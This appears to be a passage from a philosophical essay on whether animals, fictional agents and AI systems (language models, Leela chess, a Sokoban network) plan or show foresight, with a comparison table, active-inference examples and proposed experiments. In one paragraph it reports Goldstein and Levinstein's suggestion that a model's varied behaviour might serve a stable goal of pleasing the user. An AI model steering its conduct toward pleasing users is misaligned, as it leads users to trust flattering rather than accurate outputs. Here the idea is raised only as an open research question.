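The dispute over training concerns *flexibility in new situations*. An animal may take the right step because training has given that step value, or because it works out where the step leads. A test can distinguish these explanations only where no learned value can help. The ravens faced a new combination of place, delay and choice, but they had already exchanged the cap for a reward 35 times. A stricter test would offer an object that had never brought food, but that the animal could see would work in an apparatus it would meet later. This would make the requirement of means-selection more exact, because the animal would have to find a means as well as reuse one.

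*Independence from present motivation* requires an animal to act for a goal it does not currently want. If it acts only for what it wants now, its behaviour may be a response to present hunger, however long the food takes to arrive. The jays provide better evidence on this point than the apes or ravens, whose experimenters never removed the appetite for the reward. The requirement would be too strong as a definition of planning in people, since someone who shops for tonight's dinner while hungry is still planning dinner. However, her hunger makes it harder for an observer to tell whether she represents the evening, which is a good reason to test animals when they are full.

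Suddendorf and Corballis argue that full foresight also involves imagining oneself in the future. They distinguish knowing that the sun will set from picturing a sunset in detail, and they think such details let people fit their plans to an occasion that has never happened before. Raby and her colleagues doubt that planning requires imagining oneself in this way, or that any experiment could detect it in an animal that can't speak. A host, for example, can work out who should sit next to whom without picturing herself at the table. Shettleworth agrees that we can never know whether an animal is travelling mentally in time, and prefers to ask which parts of the ability different species share.

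## Which conditions each case meets, and which ones foresight requires

Shettleworth asks which parts of foresight a species has, and the same question makes sense for every case so far. The table below covers the original four conditions and two that came out of the disputes over chess, Sokoban and ravens: whether the system compares alternatives, and whether it finds another method when its usual one stops working.

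"Not shown" covers both systems that failed a test and systems that nobody has tested. The two pilots are fictional, so their marks come from Bratman's story. The means-selection column records only whether an earlier step depends on the represented later state. The column before it records whether that state is a goal.

| Case | Future encoding | Goal representation | Means-selection | Guidance of output | Comparison of alternatives | Flexibility when the means stop working |
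|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terror Bomber and the deaths | shown | shown | shown | shown | shown | shown |
| Strategic Bomber and the deaths | shown | not shown | not shown | not shown | shown | not shown |
| Pigeons that lose food by pecking | shown | not shown | not shown | not shown | not shown | not shown |
| Rats and the pellets that made them ill | shown | shown | disputed: a stored table of predictions would also pass | shown | not shown | not shown |
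| Later words read from activations | shown | not shown | not shown | not shown | not shown | not shown |
| Haiku's "rabbit" | shown | disputed: may be a forecast of a careful poet | shown, in a few poems | shown | not shown | disputed: it switched to "habit", but nobody blocked a line midway |
| Rhymes in open models | shown | disputed: may be a remembered sound | disputed: two tests of the middle words disagree | shown | not shown | disputed: a forecaster would also return to the rhyme |
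| "An" before "accountant" | shown | disputed: may be a forecast | shown, one word ahead | shown | not shown | not shown |
| Haiku's cosine of 0.8 | shown | disputed: the suggested answer may serve as evidence | shown, in a few prompts | shown | not shown | not shown |
| Leela, solved puzzles | shown | disputed: may only imitate a search | shown | shown | disputed: may judge each line separately | disputed: researchers picked boards where it gave up the sacrifice |
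| Leela, forgotten puzzles | shown | disputed: its estimate of winning stayed low | disputed: cutting the look-ahead mattered in only some | not shown | not shown | not shown |
| Sokoban network | shown | shown | shown | shown | disputed: the stronger route wins, whatever its length | shown |
| Jays storing breakfast | disputed: a rule about past scarcity would do | disputed: same rule | disputed: same rule | disputed: same rule | not shown | not shown |
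| Apes and ravens saving tools | disputed: the tool's learned value would do | disputed: same reason | disputed: same reason | disputed: same reason | disputed: learned values could also pass up a small reward | not shown |

Only a fictional pilot meets every condition without dispute. Among real systems, the Sokoban network comes closest, though it can only push boxes around a small grid. The jays seem to fall further short than the network, partly because researchers can't inspect a jay's internal processing as they can a network's. The pigeons, by contrast, fall short because they failed a test.

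### Forecasts that affect behaviour

The least demanding view is that a system has foresight if it represents a future state and the representation affects what it does. Osvath and Kabadayi's definition of flexible planning is close to this. Ordinary English gives the view some support. Strategic Bomber weighed the children's deaths before he took off, and it would be odd to say that he had no foresight about them, although he did not plan to bring them about.

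In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) write that for an internal state to represent something, it must carry information about that thing, the system must use that information, and the representation must be able to be wrong. On the least demanding view, foresight is just representation of something in the future. This view is coherent, but it treats the forecaster and the rainmaker as having the same ability.

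The best argument for the view comes from a theory called *planning as inference*, which treats choosing an action as a kind of prediction. Suppose the walker takes an umbrella on half of all rainy days. He arrives dry with probability 0.9 if he takes it and 0.3 if he doesn't. A colleague who sees him come in dry can work out how likely it is that he took it:

P(umbrella | dry) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75.

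The walker can do the same calculation before he leaves home, by assuming that he will arrive dry and asking which action best explains it. *Goal-Directed Decision Making with Spiking Neurons* describes the general method, in which the planner assumes that its actions will bring high reward and infers the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that makes this assumption most plausible. In Botvinick and Toussaint's 2012 version, the planner looks for the policy under which the reward is most likely. If the walker takes the umbrella with probability q, he arrives dry with probability 0.3 + 0.6q, so he should always take it.

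*The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* points out that perception reasons from past observations, whereas action would have to reason from outcomes that the agent only desires. An agent that takes a desired outcome as its premise and infers an action from it ignores whether it can reach that outcome. Suppose a traveller prefers Paris to Leeds and picks Paris as her goal nine times in ten. The Paris train leaves from the east platform but runs only one day in a hundred, while the Leeds train runs every day from the west platform. She can reach Paris only from the east platform, so on nine days in ten she infers that she should wait there, even though the train usually isn't running.

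*A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* avoids this problem by reasoning from a signal of success that is more likely in states with more reward. If the signal has probability 0.9 in Paris, 0.1 in Leeds and 0 for someone stuck on a platform, the east platform leads to success with probability 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 and the west platform with probability 0.1. Assuming success therefore favours the west platform by about eleven to one.

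A related theory, *active inference*, goes further and treats wanting as a kind of expecting. According to *Hierarchical Active Inference*, preferred outcomes are those with a high prior probability, so the brain needs no separate representation of their value. *Representation Wars* uses the phrase "desired (predicted) outcomes". If this account were complete, the distinction between Anscombe's two lists would disappear.

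But the mathematics keeps two. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, score each policy u by

G(u) = Σ Q(o | u) ln [ Q(o | u) / P(o) ] + ambiguity,

where the sum runs over the outcomes o that the system might observe. Q is its forecast of what it will observe if it follows u, and P is what it prefers to observe. The sum measures how far apart the two are, and the last term measures how unclear the observations would be. Suppose the walker's preference P gives "dry" 0.99 and "wet" 0.01, and his coat tells him plainly which he is, so that the last term is zero. Then G is 0.14 with the umbrella and 2.62 without it. The system chooses each policy with probability proportional to e^(−G), so he takes the umbrella 92% of the time.

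Evidence about the weather changes Q but not P, and the system changes its action to fit P. So Q works like the detective's list and P like the shopper's, though both are probabilities. As with Velleman's self-fulfilling beliefs, one kind of state can play both roles, but something must still distinguish the expectations the system revises from those it acts to fulfil.

Friston and colleagues don't think that forecasting is enough for intention. They call behaviour *reactive* if the system doesn't anticipate the consequences of its actions, as with a thermostat, *sentient* if it plans from the consequences it predicts, and *intentional* if it also works toward a particular end state. (They define "sentient" narrowly and leave open whether such a system feels anything.) An intentional system chooses actions with probability proportional to e^(−G−H), where H is an added penalty on actions that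 lead to states from which the system can't progress toward its goal. The system finds these states by working backward from the goal. In a simulation of nerve cells learning the video game Pong, the version without a goal failed when the game became harder, and adding a goal restored its performance.

They also list model-free reinforcement learning as reactive. The Sokoban network was trained this way, yet it extends routes backward from targets, which looks much more like what they call intentional behaviour. So it seems better to classify a system by what it computes than by how it learned.

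### Goal, means and guidance together

Hanna and Ameisen require both forward and backward planning, so the represented word has to cause both the later word and a context that suits it. Maar and colleagues similarly call planning successful only if the words in between make the later word more likely. In the table's terms, both groups require means-selection and guidance, and treat the represented word as the goal.

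Each requirement excludes a case that few people would call planning toward something. Without the goal requirement, Strategic Bomber would count as planning the deaths. Without the means-selection requirement, a model that already represents "Austin" when it writes "is" would count as planning that "is". Without the guidance requirement, Leela would count as planning the winning lines it doesn't play.

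Guidance is the most doubtful of the three requirements, because the man who decided to take the umbrella and then left without it did have a plan. A milder requirement is that the plan would control the output if nothing interfered. The forgetful man meets this requirement, since the phone call interfered. Leela probably doesn't, because its last layers are as much a part of it as its middle ones, so it is hard to count them as interference.

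Nainani and colleagues applied their own strict criteria to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. After the line about the carrot, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and none of its features met the criteria. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, alongside features for sounds and for compulsion ("had to grab"). But some features met the criteria on short programming problems. In one problem, the model had to write code to sort pairs by their second element, which takes an instruction containing a 1 because Python counts from 0. A feature for that 1 was active before the model wrote the comma that leads up to it. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and ended the function without the 1.

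Suppressing this feature may have damaged the network's reading of the word "sorted" and not a plan, because the feature was in the lowest layer, at that word, where a network is still identifying what it has read. The result may therefore not show an earlier step depending on a later one, though it looks that way. Nainani and colleagues say their criteria assume that subtracting a feature removes only the concept it stands for. The disappearance of the 1 adds little evidence, because there is no place left for it once the bracket closes.

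A version of Gemma without instruction training still solved the problems where the instruction-tuned model had improvised, but did worse on those where the instruction-tuned model had planned. This difference further supports the criteria, since there would be no reason to expect it if the labels were arbitrary.

### Comparison, later needs and an imagined self

Some philosophers would say that a system can meet all these conditions and still only be responding to its situation. Millière and Buckner describe a demanding standard, on which a system must be able to use its model of the world "offline" to simulate and evaluate possible futures. They discuss Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), report that probes could identify what was on each square with an error rate of 1.7%. When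 researchers flipped the network's representation of a square, its next move changed to fit the altered board. But nobody has found that it plays out several continuations to find the best one. Millière and Buckner say that its behaviour could be a sophisticated learned policy rather than planning.

The philosopher Paul Boghossian has a stricter account of reasoning, in which a person draws an inference only if she takes her premises to justify her conclusion. By that standard, the walker would have to take the rain as a reason for the umbrella, and a system that merely passes from one state to another would not be reasoning. Many philosophers reject such accounts for excluding unconscious reasoning and the reasoning of animals. Buckner has proposed a much lower minimum for reasoning, which an animal can meet by comparing a situation with others it knows, without sentences or logical rules.

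Comparing options can also be simple. The brain model in *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* represents the goal location as a preference over future observations and scores candidate action sequences against it. The walker did the same with his 0.14 and 2.62. If scoring counts as comparing, a few lines of arithmetic are enough. If it doesn't, people who require comparison need to explain what else it involves. The requirement also excludes someone who knows only one way home and sets out early to catch the last bus, although she is clearly planning.

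Suddendorf and Corballis require that an animal act for a need it doesn't yet feel and imagine itself in the future. These conditions are useful for interpreting animal experiments but fit networks badly. The Sokoban network never has an appetite, so the question of whether it can act for a need it doesn't yet feel doesn't apply. This suggests that present motivation isn't part of foresight itself.

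### A fixed amount of computation per word

Others hold that present language models can't plan, whatever researchers find in their activations. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues make the best-known argument for this in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). A language model uses the same number of layers for every token, so it takes the same time over a hard question as over an easy one of the same length, whereas working out a plan takes longer when the problem is harder. They conclude that a system with a constant time per token can't reason in a principled way on its own, and must be retrieving something that looks like an answer.

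Their example is to ask a model whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. A procedure can eventually confirm a "yes", but when the answer is "no" it may run forever. The model replies after the same delay either way, so it can't have run such a procedure. That is right, but anyone who must answer yes or no to every such question will sometimes have to guess. Most plans, such as taking an umbrella, also need only a limited amount of computation.

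Leela's policy network is a better test of the argument. It also does a fixed amount of computation for each position, yet it looks ahead to about the seventh move, as one would expect if fixed computation limits how far a network can look ahead but doesn't prevent it from doing so. Maar and colleagues accept that the argument applies to planning in the activations, but reply that models could still plan in simpler, heuristic ways, as people do when they speak.

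A chain of thought changes the argument more, because a model that writes more steps for a harder problem spends more computation on it, even though each token takes the same time. Kambhampati and colleagues reply in a footnote that this changes the original prompt or the training. But a person who does long division on paper also changes what is in front of her, and she still does the division herself. Millière and Buckner note that writing out steps lets models solve problems they can't solve in one pass, but caution that the logic of those steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is right.

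*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes to measure how much of a chain of thought a model represents before writing it. The probes' top five guesses included the right token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but the probes could predict much further ahead only on tasks with a regular pattern, such as deciding whether a list has an odd or even number of some item. If models plan over long distances, the text they write probably contains much of the plan.

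Kambhampati and colleagues also reported a test in which models plan how to restack blocks. Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 problems, but it solved none when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, a change that doesn't affect an ordinary planning program. These scores are from 2024 and are weak evidence about current models, but disguising the names is a good way to separate recognizing a familiar problem from working one out.

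*LexiCon* (2025) tested newer models on planning problems with added constraints. Models that did not write out their thinking typically failed when there was more than one constraint. Reasoning models did better but got much worse as constraints were added, and with ten, most failed on the majority of problems. Even so, the reasoning model R1 could improve its own plan, for example by carrying an object along instead of returning for it, which means it wasn't just retrieving a plan in those cases.

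*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) sets a higher standard. A guess reached by a good shortcut doesn't count as reasoning unless the system can establish from first principles that the guess is correct. Few people could do that for their everyday plans, so the standard suits proofs, not foresight.

Goldstein and Levinstein have a different doubt, about language models' dispositions. Small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to describe the model as choosing various means to one end. They consider two replies, that each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own goals, and that the varied behaviour might serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. They think the evidence is inconclusive and ask for experiments on whether strategies persist when the prompt changes.

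They also discuss agents that write software, splitting a task into parts, running tests and trying again when a plan fails. This comes closer to Bratman's marks of intention than anything in a couplet. But a user sets the agent's goal, the agent typically forgets everything between sessions, and its behaviour may come from competing influences in training. The last objection is the serious one. Anscombe's shopper may use a list that his wife wrote, and he still makes a mistake if it says butter and he buys margarine. Forgetting a plan after carrying it out doesn't undo it. But if his purchases depended on how his wife had phrased the list, he would hardly be following it.

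### What the views really disagree about

Part of the dispute is whether a goal is more than a state with a certain effect. Hanna and Ameisen's conditions concern only effects. Millière and Buckner think that a representation must also have a function, and the theories they favour usually base that function on the system's history. On such a theory, the "rabbit" state's function might be to forecast if ordinary text prediction shaped it, and to guide the output if later training on the model's own writing did. Two networks with identical weights could then differ in whether they had a goal, and no experiment on the finished networks could show which one did. Buckner has defended a forward-looking alternative, which bases function on what the system's own error correction tends to improve. This is easier to test, and it fits how Anscombe distinguishes her lists.

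Patrick Butlin, whom Millière and Buckner discuss, uses different criteria. He counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose outputs because they help it reach a goal over several steps, but says that desires also require using goals in practical reasoning. The Sokoban network therefore counts as an agent, but most language-model agents don't meet the standard for desires because designers specify their goals. These criteria allow for a goal that is more than a forecast but less than a human desire, and a plan requires only that kind of goal.

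Comparison is essential for explaining deliberation, which is one way of arriving at a plan, but not for explaining all planning. Choosing between two routes requires something that responds to both, but an agent can take the only route it knows for the sake of where it leads without comparing it to another.

Foresight probably does come in degrees, but not on a single scale. Leonard Dung, also cited in Millière and Buckner's survey, treats agency as having several dimensions, so a system can score high on pursuing goals and low on acting without being prompted. The table suggests the same for foresight. The rats adjusted to a loss of value, which nobody has tested in the Sokoban network, and the network found new routes in a way nobody tested in the rats. Neither has more foresight overall. A strict threshold is still useful for a particular question, such as whether to expect a system to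 get around an obstacle.

### Tests that would separate the views

Suppose a system has learned to go through a left-hand door to collect red tokens, which it exchanges for a reward. A right-hand door leads to blue tokens, which are worth less. An animal could learn this, and so could a game-playing network or a language model that chooses moves in a text game. An experimenter could then make three changes, the first two much like those in the lever problem:

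1. *Change the goal.* Away from the doors, red tokens stop earning anything.
2. *Break the link.* The corridors behind the doors swap, and the system learns this from inside the corridors, without using the doors.
3. *Interfere midway.* A wall closes the usual corridor after the system has entered it, while a longer way to the red tokens stays open.

Only the first response to each change should count.

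| What drives the system | Red tokens lose their value | The corridors swap | A wall closes the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored value for each action | goes left | goes left | keeps trying the old way |
| A stored table of expected states | goes right | goes left | tries whatever the old table ranks next |
| Steps worked out from the goal | goes right | goes right | takes the longer way |

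Someone who thinks an influential forecast is enough for foresight would say the stored table already has it. Someone who requires a goal, means-selection and guidance would look for what the last row describes, or would at least say that the stored table has only part of foresight. A system that forecasts an expert's moves could also match the last row if experts in its training data had met such changes. Comparing what a system does with what it predicts a stranger would do, as suggested for couplets, would help here too, using obstacles that usually defeat experts.

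To test whether a system compares options, the experimenter could keep the red tokens' value the same and make the blue ones worth more than red. A system that only follows up its favourite option would still go left. The experimenter could also test an animal just after it has eaten, to see whether it provides for a later need.

Following Kambhampati's argument, the experimenter would also rename the doors, tokens and actions, then lengthen the problem so that more steps depend on one another. If a model is retrieving a familiar plan, it should perform much worse with the new names even when the problem is short. If it is working out the steps, the names should matter little, and its errors or the amount it writes should increase with the number of steps. To address Goldstein and Levinstein's worry, the experimenter would add a control by rewording the instructions without changing the task.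 A model that changes doors because of the wording hasn't responded to the goal, so its success on the other tests would be weak evidence of foresight.

When a network fails, the experimenter can also examine its internal representations. Millière and Buckner suggest checking whether a mistake comes with a wrong representation, and whether correcting the representation corrects the mistake. If a network that walks into the new wall still represents the old corridor as open, it had a plan based on outdated information. If it represents the longer way but walks into the wall anyway, guidance failed, as in Leela's forgotten puzzles.
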